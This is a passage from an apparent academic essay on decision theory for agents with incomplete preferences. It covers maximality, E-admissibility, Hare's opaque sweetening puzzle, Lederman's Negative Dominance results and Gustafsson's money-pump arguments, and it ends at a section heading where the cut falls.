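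The advantage of the mixture can be very small. In an example from Troffaes, one option is worth 2.35 however a coin of unknown bias lands. It is maximal and is the maximin choice, but it is not E-admissible. A lottery with a 20 per cent chance of a second option and an 80 per cent chance of a third is worth 2.4 however the coin lands. Troffaes suggests that the option worth 2.35 should perhaps not count as optimal.

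Coin tosses also show that maximin violates independence. Law and poetry have the same lowest value, 4, but a coin toss between them has a lowest value of 7, so maximin ranks the coin toss above both.

Walley thinks it reasonable to assume that mixtures are available. Levi considers menus that include them the exception, and points out that if every mixture were always available, no one would ever face a choice between just two options. Although tossing a coin is easy, the mixture is an option only if the agent will accept the result.

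The best argument for permitting teaching when the agent cannot toss a coin is that no available option is better than teaching on both functions. Seidenfeld and colleagues nevertheless adopt an axiom which says that an option the agent must reject when mixtures are available is also unacceptable when they are not. An agent that resists this axiom because it values compromise for its own sake should not prefer a coin toss between law and poetry to teaching, since the toss is certain to lead to one of the extremes. In that case u₁ and u₂ don't fully represent its preferences, and the set needs a further function that ranks teaching higher. If the agent does prefer the coin toss, it is hard to see why it shouldn't pick law or poetry arbitrarily.

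### Strong maximality

Richard Bradley also thinks maximality is "too permissive", but for a different reason. He argues that if an agent is indifferent between two options on a menu, either both should be permissible or neither should. Maximality can violate this condition if the agent's preferences are not transitive.

In his example, a teacher ranks three students whose scores she knows only approximately.

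| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher counts one student as better at a subject only if that student's range lies entirely above the other's. She ranks Ann above Bob, because Ann is better at maths and their English ranges overlap. She ranks Bob and Carol equally, because Carol is better at maths and Bob is better at English. She leaves Ann and Carol unranked, because their ranges overlap in both subjects. If her ranking were transitive, she would have to put Ann above Carol. Bradley thinks she may rationally do so but does not have to.

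If the teacher has to choose one of the three for a prize, maximality permits Ann and Carol, because she ranks no one above either of them. It excludes Bob, although she ranks him equally with Carol. Bradley's rule, strong maximality, permits only Ann. Under this rule, the agent first eliminates every option to which it prefers another on the menu. It then eliminates any option it finds exactly as good as an eliminated one, and repeats this step until it can eliminate no more. The teacher eliminates Bob because she prefers Ann to him, and then Carol because she ranks her equally with Bob.

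The example depends on treating Bob and Carol as equals rather than incomparable. Suppose Bob's English score improved to 76–85. The teacher would rank the improved Bob above the original, since his English range is entirely higher and his maths is the same. But she would still rank him equally with Carol, because each would be better at one subject. By the test of small improvements, her preferences have a gap between Bob and Carol rather than indifference. If so, strong maximality no longer excludes Carol.

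Strong maximality requires the agent's preferences to be Suzumura consistent, meaning that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. This is weaker than transitivity, which also requires the agent to find the first option in any chain of weak preferences at least as good as the last. The teacher's ranking violates transitivity but is Suzumura consistent, because she does not rank Carol above Ann.

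Bradley proves that, with finitely many options, strong maximality always leaves something to choose if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent. The inconsistent agent from earlier prefers law (A) to law at slightly lower pay (A−), but is indifferent between poetry and each of them. Strong maximality rules out A− because the agent prefers A, then poetry because the agent finds it exactly as good as A−, and then A because the agent finds it exactly as good as poetry, so no options remain.

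For an agent with a utility set, strong maximality permits the same options as maximality. If such an agent prefers x to y and is indifferent between y and z, it also prefers x to z, because y and z have the same expected utility on every function. Bradley proves that the two rules coincide whenever preferences are transitive. His strong maximality rule is still a useful starting point for rules about sequences of choices, including Sami Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality.

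### Too little guidance or too much?

Maximality and E-admissibility may leave an agent with many permissible options and no way to decide between them. *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences* (2007) raises a related problem about Ellsberg's experiments. A set of probabilities can make it permissible to avoid vague odds, but it does not explain why people do. Levi's second test offers an explanation, since people who look for security would choose the known odds.

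An agent can also choose by identifying with one of the complete rankings compatible with its preferences and taking an option that is best on that ranking, a proposal by Sarah Moss that Seamus Bradley discusses in *Pick the sugar*. If the rankings come from the agent's utility functions and their averages, the agent can choose law or poetry but not teaching, as E-admissibility requires. Moss's proposal leaves open which ranking the agent should identify with, but it explains how an agent can choose an option without having had a reason to favour it over every other.

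Maximin and fixed averages have the opposite problem, because they rank all options. Maximin assigns 6 to teaching, 4 to both law and poetry, and 3 to law at slightly lower pay. It therefore ranks poetry above the lower-paid law career, although the agent had a gap between them. As we saw earlier, the equal-weight average does too. An agent that always follows one of these rules chooses as if its preferences were complete. Minimax regret also ranks all the options on a menu, but the ranking can change from one menu to another.

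A defender of maximin might reply that a complete rule for choosing does not require complete preferences. *An Axiomatic Approach to Failures in Contingent Reasoning* (Miyashita and Nakamura, 2021) describes work by Gilboa and others that connects incomplete preferences based on unanimity with complete preferences based on maximin. An agent could have gaps in its judgements about which option is better and still use maximin when it has to act.

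This reply is stronger for beliefs than for values. A cautious agent with one utility function and several probability distributions can compare its worst cases because they are all on the same scale. If the agent is instead uncertain about its values, multiplying u₂ by ten changes maximin's choice from teaching to law without changing the agent's preferences. Maximin still gives more guidance than maximality, but the extra guidance comes from the choice of scale and not from anything the agent wants.

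The permissive rules also give more guidance as the agent becomes less uncertain. Troffaes points out that under maximality and E-admissibility, a smaller set of probabilities means a smaller set of permissible options, whereas maximin usually selects a single option even in complete ignorance. The same is true of sets of utilities. If the agent decides that only u₁ matters, all three rules permit only law. Maximality and E-admissibility already permitted law while the agent was undecided, but maximin required teaching.

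## How should it rank gambles over outcomes it cannot compare?

An agent with a set of utility functions can firmly prefer one gamble to another even when it cannot compare the careers they might lead to. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires such preferences.

### Opaque sweetening

In 2010 the philosopher Caspar Hare published a puzzle called opaque sweetening. In a version with careers, the agent has its usual gap between law (A) and poetry (B). A+ and B+ add a small bonus to these careers, worth 1 on both u₁ and u₂. The bonus is too small to close the gap, so the agent also has gaps between A+ and B and between B+ and A. It must choose one of two gambles before someone tosses a fair coin.

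| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Expected utility on u₁ and u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | A (10, 4) | B (4, 10) | (7, 7) |
| Sweetened | B+ (5, 11) | A+ (11, 5) | (8, 8) |

The sweetened gamble is better on both functions, so the agent prefers it. But the agent knows in advance that it will not prefer the career it gets to the one the plain gamble would have given it. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets B+ instead of A, and if the coin lands tails, it gets A+ instead of B.

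*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) presents the puzzle as a conflict between two principles. Stochastic Dominance requires an agent to prefer gamble F to gamble G if, for every possible outcome, F is at least as likely as G to yield something at least as good, and for some outcome F is more likely to. Suppose a fair coin is tossed, and F pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, while G pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. Anyone who likes money should choose F, even though G pays more on tails, because it does not matter which side of the coin goes with which prize. The sweetened gamble also dominates the plain one, since it offers half chances of A+ and B+ instead of half chances of A and B.

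The conflicting principle, Statewise Maximality, implies that if an agent may rationally have no preference for F's outcome over G's in any state, it may also have no preference for F over G. Miriam Schoenfield defended a similar principle in 2014, as did Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield, and they permit the agent to choose either gamble. Hare, Ralf Bader, and Francis and Gustafsson think rationality requires choosing the sweetened one.

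The usual definition of stochastic dominance needs a correction before we apply it to incomplete preferences, a point Lederman credits to Jeffrey Sanford Russell. Suppose an agent has two utility functions and four possible careers. The best career is worth (10, 10), the worst is worth (0, 0), and the other two are worth (9, 8) and (8, 9). Gamble F gives a 70 per cent chance of the best career and a 30 per cent chance of the worst. Gamble G gives equal chances of the best career and the two middle ones. G has an expected utility of 9 on both functions, and F has 7, but the usual definition implies that F dominates G. For example, F has a 70 per cent chance of a career at least as good as (9, 8), while G has a two-thirds chance, because (8, 9) does not count as at least as good as (9, 8).

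Under the corrected definition, we divide both gambles into pieces of equal probability and pair each piece of F with a piece of G. F dominates G only if some pairing makes every piece of F at least as good as its partner and at least one piece better. F now fails this test because no outcome in G is bad enough to pair with the worst career. The sweetened gamble passes because we can pair A+ with A and B+ with B.

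### Deferring to a better-informed self

One argument for permitting either gamble is that an agent who knew how the coin had landed would not prefer the sweetened gamble, whichever side came up. If an agent may always adopt the attitudes of a better-informed version of itself, it need not prefer the sweetened gamble now.

Francis and Gustafsson reply that an agent may not always defer in this way. Suppose one gamble yields A+ on heads and A on tails, and another yields A on heads and A+ on tails. The agent knows that its informed self will prefer the outcome of one gamble after the toss, but it should be indifferent between the gambles before the toss.

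Even if supporters of the argument limit deference to attitudes that settle what the agent should choose, it can give the wrong answer. Suppose the agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet, and the odds are poor. Its informed self would certainly regard one of the bets as better than not betting, but the agent should still refuse to bet. Deference is reasonable when the agent knows that, once informed, it will prefer one particular option whatever happens. Nobody has explained why the agent should also defer when its informed self has no preference.

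### What it means to care about outcomes

Schoenfield has a different reason for permitting either gamble. If agents choose between gambles only to get outcomes they value, it seems wrong to require the sweetened gamble when the agent is certain that its outcome will not be better than the other's. She accuses her opponents of valuing expected value for its own sake. Lederman reports Bader's reply that Stochastic Dominance, which does not involve expected value, is enough to require the sweetened gamble.

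Francis and Gustafsson accept that gambles matter only because of their outcomes, but ask what this implies. It does not imply that an agent should maximise its chance of getting the outcome it prefers, because a 40 per cent chance of a large prize can be worth a probable small loss. It could instead mean that each state counts in favour of the gamble whose outcome the agent prefers there, and that states in which the agent has a gap are neutral. The agent would then prefer F to G whenever F's outcome is better in some state and worse in none. The following gambles, with three equally likely states, show what is wrong with this rule.

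| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A+ | B | A |
| G₂ | A | A+ | B |
| G₃ | B | A | A+ |

In state 1, G₁ yields A+ and G₂ yields A. The agent has a gap between their outcomes in states 2 and 3, so it would prefer G₁ to G₂. It would likewise prefer G₂ to G₃ because of state 2, and G₃ to G₁ because of state 3. These preferences would form a cycle, which most decision theorists regard as irrational, partly because of money pumps. An agent with u₁ and u₂ avoids the cycle because all three gambles have an expected utility of 25/3 on u₁ and 19/3 on u₂, so it is indifferent between them.

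Ryan Doody also avoids the cycle, by making the weaker claim that the agent *may* choose G₁ over G₂ but does not have to prefer it. Francis and Gustafsson object that his reasons for permitting this choice would also be reasons for preferring G₁. I think they are right if the reason is that G₁ gains something in state 1 and loses nothing in the other two states. If Doody denies that the agent should prefer G₁, he must count something in those two states against it, and then they are not neutral.

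Francis and Gustafsson propose instead that a reason to prefer a gamble must come from something the agent cares about in its outcomes, such as income or fulfilment. When there is a gap between two outcomes, these considerations are still present but do not settle the comparison. In the career example, the sweetened gamble is worse than the plain one by 5 on u₁ if the coin lands heads, but better by 7 if it lands tails. On u₂ it is better by 7 on heads and worse by 5 on tails. So on both utility functions, the possible gain is larger than the equally likely loss. An agent that ignores these differences because it has no overall preference whichever way the coin lands leaves out things it cares about.

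### From comparable outcomes to incomparable ones

Hare gave a more direct argument for the sweetened gamble. A third gamble yields A+ on heads and B+ on tails. The agent should prefer it to the plain gamble, because it gives a better outcome whichever way the coin lands. It differs from the sweetened gamble only in which side of a fair coin leads to which career. If the agent doesn't care about that difference, it should also prefer the sweetened gamble to the plain one.

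Someone who permits either gamble will deny that swapping the sides makes no difference. Francis and Gustafsson try to derive this step from cases where the agent can compare the outcomes. They call an agent coin-flip indifferent between two outcomes if it does not care which of two equally likely states leads to which outcome. They assume that an agent is coin-flip indifferent whenever one of the outcomes is at least as good as the other in every respect it cares about. Unemployment, worth (−10, 2), is worse than both law and poetry on both utility functions, so the agent should be coin-flip indifferent between law and unemployment, and between poetry and unemployment. They then try to extend this to law and poetry using four gambles over three equally likely states.

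| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ | Law | Poetry | Unemployment |
| H₂ | Unemployment | Poetry | Law |
| H₃ | Poetry | Unemployment | Law |
| H₄ | Poetry | Law | Unemployment |

The argument uses the sure-thing principle, which lets an agent ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome. H₁ and H₂ both yield poetry in state 2 and differ only in swapping law and unemployment between the other two states, so the agent is indifferent between them. H₂ and H₃ differ only in swapping poetry and unemployment, and H₃ and H₄ only in swapping law and unemployment, so the agent is indifferent within each of these pairs too. By transitivity, it is indifferent between H₁ and H₄. Both yield unemployment in state 3, so the agent can ignore that state. The two gambles then differ only in swapping law and poetry between two equally likely states, so the agent is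 coin-flip indifferent between law and poetry.

According to Francis and Gustafsson, this argument does not make law and poetry comparable. The agent can say how much better each career is than unemployment, but those two amounts need not lie on a single scale. Here, law is better than unemployment by 20 on u₁ and 2 on u₂, and poetry is better by 14 and 8. Law's improvement is larger only on u₁, so the agent has no more basis for ranking the improvements than for ranking the careers.

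### The cost of permitting either gamble

Permitting either gamble also has awkward consequences for simpler choices. Lederman tests Hare's version of Statewise Maximality on Mira, the collector who has no exact rate at which she would trade marbles for matchsticks. He adds that each extra marble is worth as much to her as the last, that the same is true of matchsticks, and that she neither seeks nor avoids risk. She can play one of two games on the same coin toss:

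- In the matchstick game, she loses four matchsticks on heads and wins four on tails.
- In the marble game, she loses two marbles on heads and wins four on tails.

On average, the matchstick game is worth nothing to her and the marble game is worth one marble, so she should prefer the marble game. But if the coin lands heads, the marble game leaves her with four more matchsticks and two fewer marbles than the matchstick game would. If it lands tails, it leaves her with four more marbles and four fewer matchsticks. She has a gap between the two outcomes in both cases, so the principle permits her to play either game.

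Hare developed a full theory, called deferentialism, on which either gamble is permissible, though he eventually rejected it. Under deferentialism, an agent may judge each state by a different function from its set, once all the functions are on a common scale. If the agent uses u₁ for heads and u₂ for tails, the plain gamble is worth 10 and the sweetened one 5. If it uses u₂ for heads and u₁ for tails, the plain gamble is worth 4 and the sweetened one 11. Each gamble is better on one of these assignments, so the agent may choose either.

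Lederman shows that the same theory permits Mira to turn down a coin toss in which she wins a hundred matchsticks on heads and loses one on tails. She can judge the win by a utility function that gives matchsticks almost no weight, and the loss by one that gives them almost all the weight. Her uncertainty about how to trade marbles for matchsticks should not matter, because no marbles are at stake. I think this objection to deferentialism is decisive and that the agent in Hare's puzzle should take the sweetened gamble.

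### Negative Dominance

A second puzzle is harder to resolve. As we saw earlier, the agent prefers a fair coin toss between law and poetry to teaching (C), because the toss is worth 7 on both utility functions and teaching is worth 6. Yet it prefers neither law nor poetry to teaching. This violates the principle Lederman calls Negative Dominance, under which an agent prefers lottery p to lottery q only if it prefers some possible outcome of p to some possible outcome of q.

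Preferring the sweetened gamble does not violate Negative Dominance, because the agent prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, even though these outcomes occur on different sides of the coin. Hare's argument rearranges the outcomes so that the sweetened gamble is better on both sides, but no rearrangement of law and poetry makes the coin toss better than teaching on either side. One can therefore require agents to prefer the sweetened gamble in Hare's puzzle and still accept Negative Dominance, a combination Lederman finds attractive.

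Lederman defends the principle by arguing that an agent with no special liking for coin tosses can only want a lottery for its prizes. If it prefers none of the prizes to what it could have instead, its preference for the lottery seems to have no basis. Maximality permits the agent to choose any of law, poetry and teaching when all three are available. If we then let a coin decide between law and poetry, the agent has to give up teaching for the toss, which Lederman finds bizarre. E-admissibility makes this less strange because it already forbids teaching when all three careers are available. But it permits teaching when the only alternative is law or the only alternative is poetry, and Lederman finds this combination implausible too.

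An agent with complete preferences satisfies Negative Dominance under any reasonable theory. If it prefers no outcome of p to any outcome of q, it finds even the worst outcome of q at least as good as the best outcome of p, so it has no reason to prefer p.

### Lederman's proof

An agent that satisfies independence must often violate Negative Dominance. Lederman proves this with a coin toss he calls the Hard Game. On heads, Mira gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles, and on tails, she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. She cannot compare either trade with keeping what she has, so Negative Dominance implies that she should not prefer to play.

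In the table, (4, −2) means a gain of four matchsticks and a loss of two marbles. The outcomes in each gamble are equally likely.

| Gamble | Compared with what she has | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) or (−4, 0) | Indifferent | The average change in matchsticks is zero |
| (0, 4) or (0, −4) | Indifferent | The average change in marbles is zero |
| (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) or (0, −4) | Indifferent | By independence, mixing the two gambles above changes nothing |
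| (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4) or (4, −4) | Preferred | Two outcomes have improved and the others are the same |
| (−2, 4) or (4, −2) | Preferred | By independence, this is as good as the gamble above |

The last step divides the four outcomes into two pairs. A coin toss between (−4, 4) and (0, 4) puts only matchsticks at stake, because Mira gains four marbles either way, so it is exactly as good as its average, (−2, 4). A toss between (4, 0) and (4, −4) puts only marbles at stake, so it is as good as (4, −2). By Independence, we can replace each pair with its average, which produces the Hard Game. Mira must therefore prefer the Hard Game to what she has, contrary to Negative Dominance.

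Lederman proves similar results for agents who, unlike Mira, care less about each additional marble, dislike risk, or are willing to make some trades between the goods. The two principles are compatible if the agent's utility set contains every function that rises with the number of marbles and matchsticks. But some of those functions give enormous weight to avoiding any loss, so this agent could not compare keeping what it has with a coin toss that wins a hundred matchsticks or loses one. Negative Dominance then holds only because the agent can rank so few gambles.

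### A theory without independence

Lederman also constructs a theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up independence. Its other two main principles are Good Expectations and the corrected form of Stochastic Dominance. Good Expectations applies only to gambles whose possible outcomes are all comparable with each other, and makes the agent indifferent between such a gamble and its average outcome.

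The Hard Game differs from a coin toss in which Mira wins four of each good on heads and loses two of each on tails, even though both games gain her one marble and one matchstick on average. Lederman's theory requires her to prefer the second game to what she has, because she can compare its two outcomes. It does not require her to prefer the Hard Game, in which she always gets more of one good and less of the other.

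The theory is consistent, but it violates independence in ways that are hard to justify. Mira is indifferent between what she has and a game with only matchsticks at stake, and she is also indifferent between what she has and a game with only marbles at stake. But in the version Lederman uses for his proof, she is not indifferent between what she has and an even mixture of those two games. Theorists usually reject independence because they think agents may be averse to risk, but Mira is not averse to risk. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman says he would like an explanation of why independence fails here, and that he would equally like one of why Negative Dominance fails if we keep independence. He remains undecided between the two principles.

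### An argument for completeness

A third possibility is to keep both principles and deny that there are any gaps. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024) develops an argument of this kind about which lives and outcomes are better, rather than which ones an agent prefers. The argument combines Negative Dominance with Personal Good, a weak version of the Pareto principle for lotteries. Suppose everyone has the same chance of existing under two lotteries. Personal Good implies that one lottery is better overall if it gives each person at least as good a chance of a good life as the other does, and gives someone a better chance.

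Suppose a life in law and a life in poetry are incomparable, and a coin toss determines the lives of two people, Paula and Quentin.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Different careers | Paula: A; Quentin: B | Paula: B; Quentin: A |
| Same career | Paula: A+; Quentin: A | Paula: B; Quentin: B |

Paula has a half chance of poetry under both lotteries, and the "same career" lottery replaces her half chance of A with a half chance of A+. Quentin's chances are the same under both. Personal Good therefore implies that the "same career" lottery is better.

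Negative Dominance implies that the "same career" lottery is not better than the other. If Paula and Quentin both become lawyers, the outcome differs from one in which they have different careers only in the life of one person, whose two possible lives are incomparable. Tarsney and colleagues assume that this makes the outcomes incomparable too, even with a small enough bonus for Paula. The same reasoning applies if both become poets. Neither outcome of the "same career" lottery is then better than either outcome of the other lottery.

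We can check this by adding up the two people's values on each of u₁ and u₂. The "different careers" lottery yields (14, 14) whichever way the coin lands. The "same career" lottery yields (21, 9) on heads and (8, 20) on tails, each of which is better than (14, 14) on one function and worse on the other, but its expected value, (14.5, 14.5), is better on both.

If Negative Dominance and Personal Good are both true, no two lives can be incomparable in this way. Tarsney and colleagues extend the argument to people who might never exist by replacing poetry with non-existence. They also extend it from individuals to groups, which is a problem for views that treat a large loss of equality and a large gain in total welfare as incomparable. With some further assumptions, they show that if outcomes are completely ordered, so are all lotteries with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities.

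A defender of incompleteness could reject Personal Good. Some egalitarians already do, because they care how equal people's lives turn out to be, not only how equal their chances were. But their reason has little to do with incomparability, and Tarsney and colleagues think a defender of incompleteness would more naturally reject Negative Dominance.

They also describe a case in which Negative Dominance and Personal Good conflict without any incomparability. One lottery has infinitely many possible outcomes, each with a larger population than the last. A good life counts as 1 and a bad life as −1, and every outcome has exactly one more bad life than good lives, so total welfare is certain to be −1. Yet each possible person has a two-thirds chance of a good life if they exist, because the people with bad lives in any outcome are those who don't exist in any smaller one. A second lottery reverses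 the good and bad lives, so its total is certain to be 1. Personal Good favours the first lottery, even though its total is certain to be lower. If total welfare determines which outcomes are better, the two principles cannot both be true without exception, so their conflict in finite cases is weaker evidence against incompleteness than it first appears.

### Uncertain pay and holiday

A case from Francis and Gustafsson gives a more direct reason to reject Negative Dominance. Someone with a job offer can choose between two contracts. The fixed contract pays $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday. The mystery contract pays either $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, depending on a coin toss.

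On average, the mystery contract offers $150,000 and 30 days, less money and less holiday than the fixed contract. If she values both linearly, she has good reason to prefer the fixed contract. But she may have no preference between the fixed contract and either package the mystery contract could yield. Suppose she thinks a day of holiday is worth somewhere between $1,000 and $4,000. At $1,000, she would prefer the $200,000 package to the fixed contract, and at $4,000, she would prefer the 55-day package. She therefore has a gap in each comparison, and her preference for the fixed contract violates Negative Dominance.

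She prefers the fixed contract because the gamble is a bad one for both money and holiday. The mystery contract might pay $40,000 more than the fixed one, but it is equally likely to pay $60,000 less. It might include 20 more days of holiday, but it is equally likely to include 30 fewer. She can see that this is a bad gamble without an exchange rate between money and holiday. Under Negative Dominance, only her overall ranking of the packages can count, which leaves out the considerations on which that ranking depends. The same explanation applies to the coin toss between law and poetry, which offers more than teaching by each of the agent's standards.

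Lederman doubts a related comparison with Personal Good. He argues that it is natural to care about what a lottery offers each person, but that abstract dimensions of value do not have interests. This seems right, but the job case does not depend on money or holiday having interests. The person choosing the contract cares about both and has her own reasons for preferring the fixed one.

Tarsney and colleagues suggest a weaker principle that keeps some of the appeal of Negative Dominance. One lottery can be better than another only if, on every acceptable way of completing the ranking, some outcome of the better lottery beats some outcome of the worse one. These outcomes can differ from one completion to another. For example, the fixed contract beats the package with 55 days if a day is worth $1,000, and it beats the package with $200,000 if a day is worth $4,000.

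The agent always satisfies this weaker principle if the acceptable completions are the functions in its utility set. If no outcome of p were better than any outcome of q on some function, p's average on that function could not be higher than q's, so the agent would not prefer p. In the example of the coin toss and teaching, law is better than teaching on u₁ and poetry is better than teaching on u₂.

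Giving up Negative Dominance still has a drawback. Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* starts from Hare's puzzle and identifies several plausible constraints that no decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences can jointly satisfy. According to Lederman, Doody argues that defenders of incompleteness must reject a principle called "Never Better, Likely Worse". This principle permits an agent to refuse a gamble that isn't better than the alternative in any state and is worse in states with a combined probability above one half.

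Lederman gives an example that does not depend on how outcomes match up with states. Suppose Mira can choose between a sure gain of one marble and one matchstick and a gamble. The gamble has a 60 per cent chance of giving her nothing, a 20 per cent chance of gaining her nine matchsticks and losing her three marbles, and a 20 per cent chance of gaining her nine marbles and losing her three matchsticks. On average it yields 1.2 of each good, so independence and her attitude to risk require her to prefer it. Yet it will probably leave her worse off than the sure gain would, and she prefers none of its outcomes to the sure gain. At any exchange rate she might adopt, at least one of the two trades would be much better than the sure gain, but she has not adopted an exchange rate. This verdict is harder to accept than the one about the two contracts, although the same reasoning leads to both.

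## Can incomplete preferences lead an agent to a dominated outcome?

An agent that follows Maximality never picks a dominated option in a single choice, but it can still reach a dominated outcome through a series of choices that each respect its preferences. An outcome is dominated if the agent strictly prefers another outcome that was available from the start. For example, the agent might give up law for poetry, and then poetry for law at lower pay. Philosophers disagree about whether such cases show that the agent's preferences are irrational. The answer depends on what the agent knows in advance and on which of its choices, if any, was a mistake.

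### Money pumps and foresight

Decision theorists first used money pumps against agents whose preferences run in a circle. In an example from 1955 that Gustafsson retells, a dean offers a candidate three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers each post to the next one down, because it carries more prestige for slightly less money. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because it pays much more. He starts with the full professorship and pays $20 to become an assistant professor, another $20 to become an associate professor, and another $20 to become a full professor again. He has then lost $60 to get back the contract he started with, and his preferences would lead him to make the same trades again.

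The candidate loses his money because he treats each trade as if it were the only one. A rational agent can still be exploited by someone who knows more, so a convincing money pump has to work against an agent that knows every offer in advance. Such an agent can use backward induction, which means working out what it would do at the last choice, taking that as given at the choice before, and so on back to the start.

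Suppose the dean charges only for the last trade. The candidate can see that if he becomes an associate professor, he will then pay to become a full professor. He would rather stay an assistant professor than end up as a full professor with $20 less, so he refuses the second trade and pays nothing.

Gustafsson shows that the dean can still get his money by changing the order of the offers. The dean first offers to let the candidate stay a full professor, with no further offers, for $20. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers him the associate professorship for free, and if he refuses that, the assistant professorship. The candidate knows that at the last offer he would choose the assistant post over the full one, so he would accept the associate post when it was offered. Refusing to pay would therefore make him an associate professor, and he would rather be a full professor with $20 less.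 So he pays for a post that he could have kept by refusing every offer.

### The single-souring pump

The agent with a gap between law (A) and poetry (B) has no circle in its preferences. On u₁ and u₂, A is worth (10, 4), B is worth (4, 10), and law at slightly lower pay (A−) is worth (9, 3). The agent holds A and knows that it faces the following choices:

1. It can keep A or move on.
2. If it moves on, it must choose between A− and B.

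Gustafsson calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump. Backward induction is little help, because the agent has a gap between A− and B and might pick either. The agent does not prefer A to B, so nothing seems to rule out moving on, and nothing then rules out taking A−. An agent that does both ends up with the lower-paid law career when it could have kept the better-paid one.

Gustafsson calls a pump *forcing* if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. It is *non-forcing* if rationality prohibits none of the steps but leaves at least one optional. The dean's rearranged offers are a forcing pump, because the candidate's preferences require him to pay. The single-souring pump is non-forcing, because the agent may keep A, and if it moves on, it may take B.

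This makes the pump a poor way to make money. If the agent tossed a coin for each choice, it would keep A half the time, end up with B a quarter of the time and A− a quarter of the time. The exploiter would collect the difference in pay only when the agent ended up with A−. When the agent ended up with B, the exploiter would have traded B for A, which it may not have wanted to do.

A− is a dominated outcome whether or not anyone profits from it, so the exploiter's poor prospects do not settle whether the agent is rational. The souring could be a loss of money, a longer commute or a duller office, as long as the agent cares about it. Gustafsson's argument depends on the possibility that an agent reaches A− with full knowledge of its options and without making any choice that goes against its preferences.

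### Which choice was the mistake?

Gustafsson's argument begins with the principle of unexploitability, under which an agent that knows its decision problem in advance violates a requirement of rationality if it ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. For the single-souring pump, he uses the slightly broader premise that it is irrational to move on and then take A− when A was available at the first choice. This premise also covers agents that do not start out with A.

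The argument also needs a souring of A that still has a gap with B. Gustafsson's definition of a gap guarantees such a souring for at least one of the two options, and his symmetry assumption guarantees one for the other. The single-souring pump could do without this assumption, since we could use the letter A for whichever option has such a souring. His stronger pump needs the assumption because it uses sourings of both options.

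Symmetry is a modest assumption for an agent with a utility set. In Dubra and colleagues' version of the theory, a small enough souring of either option leaves each of them ahead on some function. Evren's version allows an exception. It leaves a gap between A and D, the law career with more time for writing, which is worth (10, 5). The gap remains if D loses half a point on each function, but if A loses half a point on each instead, D is better on both and the gap closes.

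Gustafsson considers another possible exception, in which someone might be unable to compare existing with never existing. It is hard to see what a slightly worse version of never existing would be. He sets such cases aside by restricting the argument to options that could result from a decision the agent might actually face.

The most important premise is the principle of rational decomposition: if an agent whose beliefs and preferences are not irrational makes a sequence of choices that violates a requirement of rationality, then at least one of those choices was irrational. Gustafsson argues that agents act at particular moments, so if a sequence could be irrational even though the agent did nothing irrational at any moment, the prohibition on the sequence could never prevent the agent from completing it.

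Taking both steps towards A− is irrational, so by this principle at least one of the steps must be irrational. Gustafsson argues that the second step is not. A is no longer available by then, and he accepts decision-tree separability, on which only what can still happen bears on a choice. The agent has a gap between the remaining options, A− and B, so it may rationally pick either. The first step must therefore be the irrational one. He adds that the agent would also regret this step, because it gave up A, which it prefers to A−.

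The remaining case is the agent that moves on and then takes B. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson held that moving on is irrational only if the agent then takes A−. He later rejected this view because it makes whether a choice is rational depend on what happens afterwards. His 2022 argument instead assumes future-choice independence, which says that whether a choice is rational may depend on what the agent expects to do later, but not on what it actually does. Under this assumption, since moving on is irrational if the agent then takes A−, it is also irrational if the agent then takes B.

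The resulting precautionary principle requires an agent to take A when the alternative is a later choice between A− and B, unless it prefers B to A−. An agent that follows this principle is safe from the single-souring pump, so the pump cannot by itself show that rationality requires completeness. However, the agent may not give up law for a later choice between poetry and a lower-paid law career, even though it could have chosen poetry over law in a direct choice.

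### Rabinowicz's counterexample

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz offered the single-souring pump as a counterexample to rational decomposition. He describes an agent that is undecided between two complete rankings. One, which u₂ produces, puts B first, then A, then A−. The other, which u₁ produces, puts A first, then A−, then B.

According to Rabinowicz, giving up A for B is not irrational, because the first ranking supports it. Giving up B for A− is not irrational either, because the second ranking supports it. But both rankings put A above A−, so making both trades is irrational even though neither trade is irrational on its own.

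The example shows how two trades that each raise one utility function can together lower both. The first trade gains 6 on u₂ and loses 6 on u₁. The second gains 5 on u₁ and loses 7 on u₂, leaving the agent down 1 on each function. A committee could do the same thing if two members took turns deciding and each ignored what the other had done.

Gustafsson first replies that the example relies on the agent treating each trade in isolation. An agent with foresight knows that if it gives up A, it will next have to choose between B and A−, so its first choice is between keeping A and facing that later choice. Rabinowicz suggested changing the example so that the agent is mistakenly confident that it will keep B. The first trade then looks reasonable even to an agent that looks ahead.

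Gustafsson replies that his main argument for decomposition still applies to the revised example, because the irrationality of the sequence does not guide the agent at any moment. A defender of the example could answer that this irrationality guides the agent at the last moment, when the agent can still refuse to complete the sequence. Gustafsson anticipates this answer and argues that if the agent must refuse A− at the last moment, then taking A− is an irrational choice, and rational decomposition is true.

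That seems correct, but it only changes what is in dispute. Someone who thinks the agent must refuse A− because it earlier gave up A is rejecting separability, not decomposition. Rabinowicz's example is a problem for decomposition only if the second trade remains blameless, and in that case we can ask what the agent did wrong and when. A defender might say that it did nothing wrong. It made a reasonable prediction about itself, the prediction turned out to be false, and it ended up worse off than it could have been, as people with reasonable but false expectations often do. A defender who replies this way gives up the premise that ending up with A− is always irrational.

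### A pump that forces the agent to pay

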